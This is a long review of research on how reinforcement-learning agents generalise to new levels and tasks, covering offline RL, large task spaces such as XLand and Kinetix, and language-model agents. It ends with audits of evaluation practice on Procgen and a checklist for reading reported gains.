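Agents that learn offline, from a fixed dataset, cannot choose what to learn about, so they should generalise worse than online agents if collecting one's own data matters. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) compared online reinforcement learning with offline reinforcement learning, behaviour cloning and sequence modelling, and found that the offline methods did worse in new environments. An earlier version, *A Study of Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describes the datasets, which come from Procgen and from WebShop, a shopping website where the agent follows written instructions. The agents learned from a limited number of levels or instructions and were then tested on new ones.

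This result is consistent with the claim but does not establish it, because an online agent also gets to correct its current mistakes and uses a different learning algorithm. A cleaner test would train an offline learner on the complete record of an online agent's training, with the same algorithm and number of updates. If the offline learner still generalised worse, the online agent's advantage would probably come from acting for itself.

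Other findings suggest that the contents of the data matter, however they are collected. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* also reports that the diversity of a dataset mattered more than its size. Park et al. (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that offline agents often fail in states their data do not cover, and that data from a mediocre policy can help if they cover a wide range of states. Their conclusion is about familiar environments, but their reasoning is similar to that of Jiang and colleagues.

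The algorithms may also be at fault. The offline reinforcement learning methods that Mediratta and colleagues tested did not outperform behaviour cloning. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this can mean either that the dataset contains too little information to do better or that the algorithm has overfitted its value estimates. Results from Güzel and colleagues give some support to the second explanation. Their agents, which trained inside a learned world model, beat offline methods in all seven Procgen games tested, so the datasets evidently contained more useful information than those methods extracted. However, these agents did choose their own actions, though only in imagined levels.

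*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) examines pessimism in these algorithms. Offline methods often lower the estimated value of actions missing from the data, because the agent cannot test them. Some researchers had argued that too much pessimism harms generalisation. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, in environments with a suitable symmetry, even extreme pessimism can be harmless if it affects equivalent situations equally, but that mild pessimism can be very harmful if it affects them unequally.

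They tested this on the robot arm by training networks on pessimistic values of their own design. When the largest error was 1, about as large as the best possible return, agents trained with symmetric or asymmetric errors both got a perfect training score. In new positions, they scored 0.99 with symmetric errors and 0.68 with asymmetric errors. When the largest error was 10, the scores in new positions were 0.99 and 0.23, but asymmetric errors of that size also halved the training score.

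Real datasets rarely cover equivalent situations equally, so Weltevrede and colleagues also tried to restore the symmetry with augmentation. They trained IQL, a common offline method, on data from a single shoulder position, using copies rotated by multiples of 90°:

| Quality of the data | No augmentation | Rotated copies added to the data | Penalty for acting differently on rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
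| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The penalty works on the same principle as DrAC's. The study shows that an agent can generalise well without collecting any data itself. With expert data from one position and the right penalty, the arm came close to the best possible score at angles it had never seen, although the designers had to specify that rotation makes no difference. The study has no online agent for comparison, so it cannot show whether self-collected data is better.

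## Large-scale training on many tasks, and language-model agents

Most of the earlier trials changed the agent and kept the standard training environments. A few large projects instead used fairly ordinary algorithms and focused on providing many varied training tasks. In Procgen, agents trained on a few hundred levels performed worse on new levels than on their training levels, and training on thousands of levels closed this gap. The large projects tested whether variety also helps when goals or rules change from task to task.

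### XLand: millions of tasks with a stated goal

DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team introduced XLand, a three-dimensional environment for simulated players, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A task combines a world, a game and a set of other players. A program generates the terrain and scatters objects such as cubes, spheres and pyramids over it. A game consists of a goal for each player, which the program assembles from simple relations such as "hold the purple sphere" or "be near the yellow cube". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is to stay out of sight.

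The agent receives its goal as an input, whereas the CoinRun agents had to infer theirs from rewards. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on about 3.4 million tasks, which included some 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The system kept discarding tasks that were too easy or too hard for the current agent.

The agents earned at least some reward on every held-out task that a person could solve, though this is a weak standard. They also played Hide and Seek, Capture the Flag and Tag well, even though these games were excluded from training. The agents often moved objects around until they happened to reach their goal, which works when mistakes only waste time.

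On some harder tasks, the team trained the agents for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. The agents then learned tasks that other agents could not learn from scratch, but this result is not zero-shot.

### AdA: learning within a few attempts

In the first version of XLand, goals varied but objects always behaved the same way. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team introduced a second version in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), adding production rules that turn objects into other objects under certain conditions. For example, a black cube might appear when a yellow sphere touches a purple pyramid, and another pair of objects might vanish on contact. The rules differ between tasks, and the agent cannot always see them. The generator can produce more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

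The team's agent, AdA, plays the same task several times in a row. Its weights stay fixed during the test and the world resets after each trial, but its memory carries over, so in the third trial it can avoid a pairing that failed in the first. RL², one of the methods that Packer and colleagues tried, works on the same principle.

In such a test, the score on the first trial shows how well the agent handles an unfamiliar task, and the rise from the first trial to the last shows how well it learns the task's rules. If a hidden rule decides which of two pairings destroys the objects, no agent can reliably succeed on the first trial, but a good one should succeed on the second. AdA's scores on held-out tasks rose over its trials, and on 30 hand-made tasks it improved about as fast as human players.

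The team also varied the number of training tasks, and agents trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion did better than agents trained on tasks from a pool of 200 million. Larger networks and a curriculum of tasks at the edge of the agent's ability also helped, so the results do not show that variety alone would have been enough.

### Kinetix: new machines, same physics

DeepMind did not release XLand. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces an open alternative. Its generator makes two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one but not a red one. Depending on how the parts fit together, this may mean driving a car, walking a robot or throwing a ball.

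*Kinetix* trained an agent on tens of millions of random tasks and tested it on 74 levels designed by people. As in *Frogs*, this is a stricter test than using new levels from the same generator. The agent solved some of the levels zero-shot. With further training on a particular level, it did much better than an agent trained on that level from scratch, and it solved some levels that the other agent never learned to solve.

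### Craftax: endless levels with fixed rules

*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) reports that an ordinary algorithm with 20 times the standard training budget did much better on Craftax than the first methods. The agent, which has 14 million parameters, learned from scratch over 20 billion steps using PPO and an LSTM, a common kind of network with memory. It reached level 6 of the dungeon, the fire realm, and its return of 162 is 71% of the maximum.

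Little of this could have come from luck. In 1,000 episodes, a network with random weights unlocked only 14 of the 67 achievements that Cornelisse counts. But the agent needed 20 billion steps of practice, which would take about 127 years at five steps per second, roughly the speed at which Matthews and colleagues played. One of them, who knew the game's mechanics well, first completed every achievement in a single run after about five hours of play.

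Every episode takes place in a new world, so the agent cannot have earned its score by memorising maps. But apart from the potions, the rules stay the same, as in Procgen. The same materials make the same armour in every world, and a fire elemental always has the same weaknesses. To test whether the agent can handle new rules, an experimenter would have to change a recipe or a creature's weakness after training.

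The other task spaces also keep some things fixed:

| Task space | Changes between tasks | Stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| XLand, 2021 | Terrain, objects, goals, other players | How objects behave |
| XLand, 2023 (AdA) | Terrain, objects, goals, production rules | The kinds of rule that can occur |
| Kinetix | Shapes, joints, motors, starting positions | The laws of motion and the goal |
| Craftax | Maps, positions of creatures, effects of potions | Recipes, types of creature, rewards |

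The evidence for handling new rules is strongest for AdA, but even its held-out rules are new combinations of parts seen in training. An agent trained on billions of such combinations has learned what kinds of rules to look for.

### Reinforcement learning that starts from a language model

All of these agents began with random weights. A large language model instead starts with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining on text, and developers now often train such models further with online reinforcement learning. The model reads a description of the current state, writes its reasoning and an action, and then reads the environment's response.

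Many of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped objective but needs no value function. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets the advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every action in the successful attempts gets an advantage of 1.73 and every action in the failed ones gets −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This kind of reinforcement learning can therefore only start from tasks the model already solves sometimes.

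Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on one environment at a time, then tested them on four others. In WebShop the model shops online, in SearchQA it answers questions with the help of a search engine, and in TextCraft it crafts items from Minecraft. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, and BabyAI is a grid world. These are the 7B model's scores in per cent:

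| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, scores in unseen environments rose by 3.32 points for the 3B model and 3.44 points for the 7B model. These gains were less than a tenth of those in the training environments, which averaged about 51 and 41 points. Scores in unseen environments rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unseen environment, and fell in the other 12.

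The largest gain for the 7B model was from SearchQA to WebShop, plausibly because both environments require searching. The original model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search box, whereas the trained model searched for the key details.

The largest loss was on WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training on BabyAI. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues believe the model came to depend on this list. But the 3B model had the same training and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36, so dependence on the list cannot be the whole explanation unless it affects only the larger model.

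Training on several environments gave better results overall. Models trained on all five in sequence performed about as well as models trained on a mixture, with relatively little forgetting. However, these models had trained in every environment, so their scores don't measure performance in unseen ones.

### Which environments do the least damage elsewhere?

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, looked for properties of a training environment that help a model keep its abilities in other environments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (simulated laboratory experiments) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). They measured how rich the state information was by the average number of characters in a description, and how complex the planning was by the average number of steps per episode, counting every failure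 as 50 steps. The last column of the table shows the average change in success rate over the three environments that each model did not train on.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per episode | Change in the other environments (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

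The two environments with both long descriptions and long tasks did the least harm. Realism did not seem to matter, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld imitates a home. But four environments are too few to separate the effects of these two properties from those of other differences between the environments, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative. ALFWorld's tasks are also only slightly shorter than SciWorld's.

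All of the averages are negative, whereas Xi and colleagues found small gains. One likely reason is that this Llama model had already been trained on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, because it could hardly solve some of the tasks without them. Its later losses in those environments are partly due to forgetting rather than to difficulty with unfamiliar tasks.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues changed one of the properties directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue, to the descriptions in about half of the training episodes. The method is a textual counterpart of image augmentation. In all six comparisons, it raised the success rate in the other environments, by 6% to 33% relative to training without the added text. (The paper reports gains of up to 42.5%, but these do not follow from the success rates it lists.) In most cases,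 the models still did worse in the other environments than before reinforcement learning.

### River: new subjects, same interface

Transfer was much better in a study where the interface stayed the same. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Its recipe, River, first removes faulty training environments. An automated review found problems in more than 60% of about 15,000 environments, including checks that could reward a wrong solution. About 3,500 remained after a further test of whether a strong model could solve the tasks. River also subtracts a small amount from the advantage whenever the model issues a command similar to an earlier one and gets a similar result.

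The 8B model averaged 19.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 12.5% before reinforcement learning and 17.8% for the best other model of the same size. In a separate comparison using models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, training on the 3,500 selected environments improved performance more than training on the whole collection, which suggests that adding tasks does not always help if many of them reward the wrong thing.

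Yao and colleagues also trained the 8B model on only two of the eight kinds of task, debugging and systems work, using about 800 environments. It solved 49.2% of about 300 held-out tasks of all eight kinds, compared with 32.3% before reinforcement learning and 53.9% after training on all eight. The average gain was about 17 points in the six untrained kinds and 14 in the two trained ones. However, all the tasks came from the same collection and used the same terminal. The model had to apply familiar commands to new subjects, whereas the models of Xi and colleagues also had to handle new kinds of observation and action.

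Yao and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits that reinforcement learning teaches and that apply to any subject, such as giving up on an approach that keeps failing. In their view, the earlier stages, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on recorded examples), teach individual skills, such as running a test program. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning were still rare afterwards, but the model combined its skills differently on each task. A statistical model given only an agent's habits also predicted success much better than one given only the skills the agent had used.

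These are correlations, which can mislead. Agents that checked their work before finishing succeeded more often, but when the team rewarded checking in one trial, the agents checked more and did no better overall. Penalising repetition did improve performance.

### SIMA 2 in games it had never played

SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025) is a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games from the screen image with a virtual keyboard and mouse. It is a Gemini language model trained further on a mixture of data, including many recordings of human play, and then with online reinforcement learning. The team kept Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA out of this training.

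SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 points in both Minecraft and ASKA. It completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. People who had never played these games succeeded at their first attempt on about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team warns against comparing these figures closely with the agent's, because people failed mostly by running out of time, while the agent failed mostly by exploring badly.

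SIMA 2 later practised in ASKA on tasks that Gemini scored. At first it succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually on all of them. This improvement came from further training, and the same Gemini-based system supplied both the training reward and the final scores.

### ARC-AGI-3: hidden rules and hidden goals

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small abstract games that, unlike SIMA 2's tasks, come without instructions. Players have to find out by acting what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The games are therefore a more direct test of how well an agent handles new rules and goals than Craftax or Kinetix. A model can learn during a game from its record of past moves, as AdA does through its memory, so the score measures both this adaptation and what the model can do from the start.

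When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but frontier models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

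Language-model agents can therefore now work out unfamiliar rules and goals, at least in small games. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by 30 points, which shows how much a score can depend on the software around the model.

### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

Some of a language model's skill at a game comes from pretraining, and it is hard to tell how much, whereas an agent that starts from random weights gets all of its skill from training on the game.

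One difficulty is that the model's training data may include material about the test. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four general-purpose agents a newly generated world and the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon. They succeeded in just over 27 hours, after writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times. This tested the agents in a new world but not in a new game. The SIMA Team included Minecraft among its tests partly to see how far its agent could rely on Gemini's prior knowledge of the game.

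Obscure games reduce this problem, but they don't remove the general skills that pretraining also supplies. The 7B model of Xi and colleagues scored 67% on BabyAI before the study's reinforcement learning and 80% after training on SearchQA, so only the extra 13 points can come from that training. Yao and colleagues found that earlier training also affects how much reinforcement learning can add. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on a narrow set of examples and another on a diverse set of the same size. The two copies performed about equally well at first, but after identical reinforcement learning, the one trained on diverse examples performed clearly better.

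Pretraining alone is not enough either. Without training on game actions, a Gemini model of the type used for SIMA 2 succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in SIMA 2's training games, and a larger Gemini model succeeded on 7.0%. But SIMA 2's lead over SIMA 1 in unseen games could come from its different base model, its training on human play or its reinforcement learning.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores have the same limitation. Between March and November, developers could have improved the pretraining, the reinforcement learning or the software around the model. They could also have trained on similar games once the format was public. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, an experimenter would have to test one model before and after that training, with the same software, on games invented after all of the model's training data was collected.

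## Audits of how generalisation is measured

Procgen scores, like those on ARC-AGI-3, depend partly on the test software. A PPO agent gives each action a probability, and the test program can either sample an action according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In September 2026, Keshari reported that this choice alone can determine whether an agent scores well above chance or below it.

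### A random player on the same levels

Keshari trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, using 200 easy levels per game. Each game had six agents, three with the IMPALA network and three with a variant that combines image features at several scales, with three seeds per network. Every agent then played its training levels and 100 new levels under both rules. The *random floor* is the average return on the same levels of a policy that picked each of the 15 actions with equal probability.

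These are the returns on new levels, averaged over the six agents:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

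In Miner, sampling actions earned five times the floor, while always taking the most probable action with the same networks earned less than the floor in all six runs. In Fruitbot, taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling in all six runs. Therefore, no single correction can convert scores under one rule into scores under the other.

An agent that always takes its most probable action may get stuck repeating a useless move, as the theory of Ghosh and colleagues predicts. Procgen's duplicate actions could also explain why this rule gives different results from sampling. In Miner, three of the 15 actions move the agent left. If an agent gives each of them a probability of 0.2 and gives "down" 0.4, it goes left 60% of the time when it samples, but always goes down when it takes the most probable action.

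Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the most probable move. This changed the move on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, yet both scores stayed below the floor, so getting stuck is the more likely explanation. The test is not conclusive, because the grouping of actions may have been imperfect. Adding up the probabilities also lowered the average score in StarPilot from 17.9 to 14.7.

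Duplicate actions also distort *entropy*, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads probability across its actions. Researchers can use it to judge whether a policy has settled. The Miner agents' entropy was 77% of the maximum, but two thirds of it came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects, so the figure makes their policies look less settled than they were.

### Gaps between scores near chance

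At 10 points per solved level of Heist, the sampling agents solved about 29% of new levels and the random player about 32%. Keshari also trained agents on Heist and two other games for 25 million steps, the usual budget for easy Procgen levels:

| Heist | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| 8 million steps, sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
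| 8 million steps, most probable | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 25 million steps, sampled | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| 25 million steps, most probable | 3.55 | 0.92 | 2.62 |

Judged by the gap, the agents trained for 8 million steps generalise better when they take their most probable actions. But both of the returns behind that gap are worse than chance. After 25 million steps, the sampling agents had clearly learned their training levels, with no measurable benefit on new ones. (The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training length is not the only difference.)

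Keshari's floor also makes some published results look weaker. On Heist, plain PPO had test returns of 2.4 in the LEEP trials and 2.5 in the EDE trials, and EDE had 1.5. All three are below the floor, and below the 3.5 that Cobbe and colleagues list for an agent trained without seeing the screen. The comparison is rough because the test levels and procedures differ, but a method that beats PPO on Heist may only match a random player. ExpGen evidently did much better than a random player, solving 74% of new levels.

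Keshari's agents were weak, with an average normalised test score of 0.19 after 8 million steps. This was partly because training was short and probably also because Keshari left out the usual rescaling of rewards. The study covers one algorithm and half of Procgen's games, with few seeds. Agents with more training often have stronger preferences, which should bring the two rules closer to agreement. In StarPilot they already nearly agree. The floor is also easy to exceed, since the Dodgeball agents were above it but still scored less than an agent trained without seeing the screen.

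### What twelve codebases do

Keshari then read the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025, including those for RAD, DrAC, PLR and EDE. Eleven test agents on new levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents. Nine of these don't explicitly set the rule for selecting actions in their test code. Three rely on a default setting, and six reuse the sampling step from training. DrAC's code sets the rule explicitly, and Impoola's has an option for it. The twelfth project, PPG, trains on the full range of levels and has no held-out test in its released code.

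These findings do not make the published scores wrong. Keshari found no project that measured training and test returns by different procedures, and because all eleven sample actions, their policy-gradient agents can be compared without correcting for the action rule. But the scores describe agents that sample, so if a developer who wants predictable behaviour has the same agent always take its most probable action, the published score could be far too high or somewhat too low. The review covered only released code, and researchers may have used other scripts for their papers.

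Six of the eleven projects report a running average of test episodes played during training, instead of testing the finished agent. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar procedure that uses results from the last 100,000 of 25 million steps. Such an average combines results from several versions of the policy, so it lags behind an agent that is still improving. The lag is probably small by the end of training, but Keshari did not measure it.

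### Too few runs

Two runs of the same algorithm can end with very different scores, because chance affects the network's initial weights and what the agent tries. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* by running five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drawing small sets of those runs to imitate ordinary studies. Using the median score across games, they needed about 25 runs to establish a true improvement of 25%, and about 100 runs for one of 10%. Most studies use between three and ten runs. More are often impractical, since five runs on each of 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

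The choice of average matters as well. Take two invented methods and eight games:

| Method | Normalised scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 in six games, 1.0 in two | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 in three games, 0.4 in five | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A has the higher mean because of two games, while B has the higher median, which would be the same if B scored 0.4 on every game. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, here the average of the middle half of all runs, because it is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. Readers also need the scores for each game, because the interquartile mean cannot show whether better scores elsewhere make up for three total failures. The choice of measure also affects real comparisons. For example, EDE beat IDAAC on the median and the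 interquartile mean but only roughly equalled it on the mean.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting an interval around every average, calculated with a *stratified bootstrap*. A program randomly draws runs from each game with replacement, taking as many as the study had for that game, and then recalculates the average over all the games. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting averages form the interval.

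Bootstrap intervals work well with ten runs per game but are too narrow with three. For example, if three runs of one game had returns of 4, 6 and 11, no resampled set could average less than 4 or more than 11, so the bootstrap interval would be 4 to 11. A standard calculation that assumes normally distributed returns would give roughly −2 to 16. Pooling many games reduces the problem but does not remove it.

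Agarwal and colleagues estimated how likely one method is to beat another on a randomly chosen Procgen game. For several published improvements, the probability was only 50–70%. The bandit version of DrAC had a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, even though its average score relative to PPO is higher. Games with low PPO scores inflate such averages, so Agarwal and colleagues advise against dividing by PPO's score.

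They also advise against sorting results into "significant" and "not significant", and Keshari's BigFish result shows why. All six agents scored above the random floor, but the difference was not significant after a correction for testing eight games. This is not evidence that the agents played at chance, because there were only six runs and the two networks had very different averages, 4.4 and 1.2.

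The choice of test levels can change whether a difference between networks is statistically significant. Keshari compared the two networks' test returns on Heist using three random selections of levels. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the networks were equal, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. A researcher who used only the first selection could have reported a significant difference.

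### A competition with hidden games

Researchers usually develop and evaluate a technique on the same games. The NeurIPS 2020 Procgen competition added four games that entrants could not see: Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. Entrants submitted training programs, and the organisers used each program to train a new agent on every game. The hidden games therefore tested whether a training method works on an unfamiliar game, but did not test whether a trained agent can switch games.

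In the generalisation track, agents had 200 training levels, 8 million steps and two hours on one graphics processor, then played 1,000 randomly drawn levels. A second track had no limit on the number of training levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* gives the average normalised scores over all 20 games, including these:

| Entry | Base algorithm | 200 levels (rank) | Unlimited levels (rank) |
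|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | PPG | 0.61 (1) | 0.77 (1) |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.53 (2) | 0.67 (7) |
| Gamma | PPG | 0.49 (5) | 0.72 (3) |
| Joao Schapke | P3O, which reuses old data | 0.44 (8) | 0.73 (2) |
| Three Thirds | Reactor and SAC | 0.37 (10) | 0.69 (6) |
| Organisers' baseline | PPO | 0.20 (11) | 0.37 (11) |

The paper's text credits PPG with the top two places for generalisation, but its own ranking has PPO second and the other PPG team fifth. The two tracks also produced quite different orders, which is further evidence that learning quickly and generalising from few levels are separate skills. (Teams could enter a different program in each track.)

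The most instructive result came from the MSRL team, which kept the basic PPO algorithm but enlarged the network, added an L2 penalty and carefully tuned the hyperparameters. These changes raised the score from the baseline's 0.20 to 0.53, a larger improvement than most new techniques have shown over PPO. Tuning may have mattered more than usual because training time was so short. Even so, a new method's advantage over PPO is weak evidence for the method if only that method was carefully tuned.

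Published techniques had mixed success. TRI found that random image shifts were the most consistent augmentation and, like Gamma, applied augmentation in the auxiliary phase. MSRL got no benefit from augmentation, dropout or batch normalisation. The fourth-placed entrant, ttom, gained most from a wider network, but averaging each final feature map, as Impoola later did, also helped. An exploration bonus slightly sped up ttom's training but didn't improve the result.

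As a compromise between the two action rules, Gamma's agent sampled actions from sharpened probabilities. For example, squaring and rescaling probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.69 and 0.31. Sharpening raised Gamma's scores in every game.

The competition is weaker evidence about unfamiliar games than its design suggests. The hidden games made up only a fifth of the final score, and the ranking does not list their scores separately. Each entry's score was the best of three trials, which favours methods whose results vary widely between trials. Agarwal and colleagues found on Atari that reporting maximum scores could make the weaker of two algorithms look better.

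### What a seed hides

More runs and better ways of averaging scores cannot show which kinds of change an agent can handle. Cobbe and colleagues consider Procgen ideal for evaluating generalisation because its levels are diverse. Kirk and colleagues object that the experimenter can choose only a seed, which sets everything in a level at once. If an agent fails on new Heist levels, the score does not show whether the unfamiliar maze or colours caused the failure. To find out, the experimenter would have to label the levels or separate these factors in the generator.

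One proposal is to use environments in which the experimenter controls the important factors and a generator fills in the rest. Two existing examples are Obstacle Tower, which generates its layouts but has adjustable visuals, and MiniHack, where a designer can specify as much or as little of a level as needed.

An experimenter who controls an environment's parameters can test new combinations of familiar values separately from values outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues want a separate score for each kind of test, so that someone building a robot for icy ground, for example, can choose a method by the relevant score.

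The objection is convincing when the aim is to diagnose a failure. CoinRun agents passed seed-based tests for years before Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and found that the agents ignored it. But an adjustable coin position would have exposed this only if somebody had thought to adjust it. A generator can also vary things that nobody listed as factors, which is a good reason to combine seeds with adjustable factors, as Kirk and colleagues suggest.

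### Is evaluation the bottleneck?

Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, blames poor evaluation for researchers still using variants of PPO a decade after its invention. Vinitsky argues that nobody cares about Atari for its own sake, so anyone who publishes a new algorithm implicitly promises that its gains will carry over to some other, unnamed problem. Researchers have no agreed way to turn benchmark results into a ranking of algorithms they can trust for that problem. They take the idea from a paper, ignore its results and keep using PPO, which has already worked in games, robotics and language models.

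"Generalisation" here means that a training method works on new problems, not that a trained agent performs well on new levels. Results for LEEP and EDE support the complaint about rankings. LEEP beat PPO on most games in its original trial but on few in a later one, and EDE beat PPO on only half of the Procgen games. In both cases, someone with a new game would have had little basis for choosing between the methods.

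The claim that better algorithms already exist is harder to support. MSRL's second place suggests that PPO is strong when well tuned, and Beukman and colleagues kept it improving for a trillion steps. Some alternatives also failed for reasons that better evaluation would not change. For example, LEEP could not learn even its training levels in Miner. Knowledge does sometimes accumulate, since wider networks helped in the Procgen study, the competition and the Impoola trials. Vinitsky's account of how researchers read papers is plausible, but the post contains no data on it.

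Researchers in robotics and language modelling have similar complaints. Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna, who called evaluation "the bottleneck" because it takes so long to get a clear signal once robots perform fairly well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that language models trained on a benchmark's training set score nearly the same as those trained on its test set. They conclude that such benchmarks cannot reliably distinguish further progress. The result could also mean that the models generalise well to new questions of the same kind, though this would be little evidence that they generalise to other kinds.

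Vinitsky proposes testing on a very large number of environments to reduce the influence of a few lucky games. Fast implementations such as PufferLib would make this practical. Vinitsky concedes that the environments might still be unlike the problems people care about, and that fast simulators favour methods limited by the supply of experience over those limited by the time spent updating the network.

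### A checklist for reading a reported gain

- Look for the training and test returns themselves, not just the gap or a percentage of PPO's score.
- Compare both returns with a random policy's on the same levels.
- Check whether the agent sampled its actions, and whether the score comes from the finished agent, a running average or the best of several trials.
- Count the runs per game and look for an interval. With three runs, assume that the true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests.
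- Read the scores for individual games, and see whether the gain survives without the best two.
- Check that the baseline had the same training steps, network size and amount of tuning.
- Identify what changed between training and test, and what stayed the same on every level.
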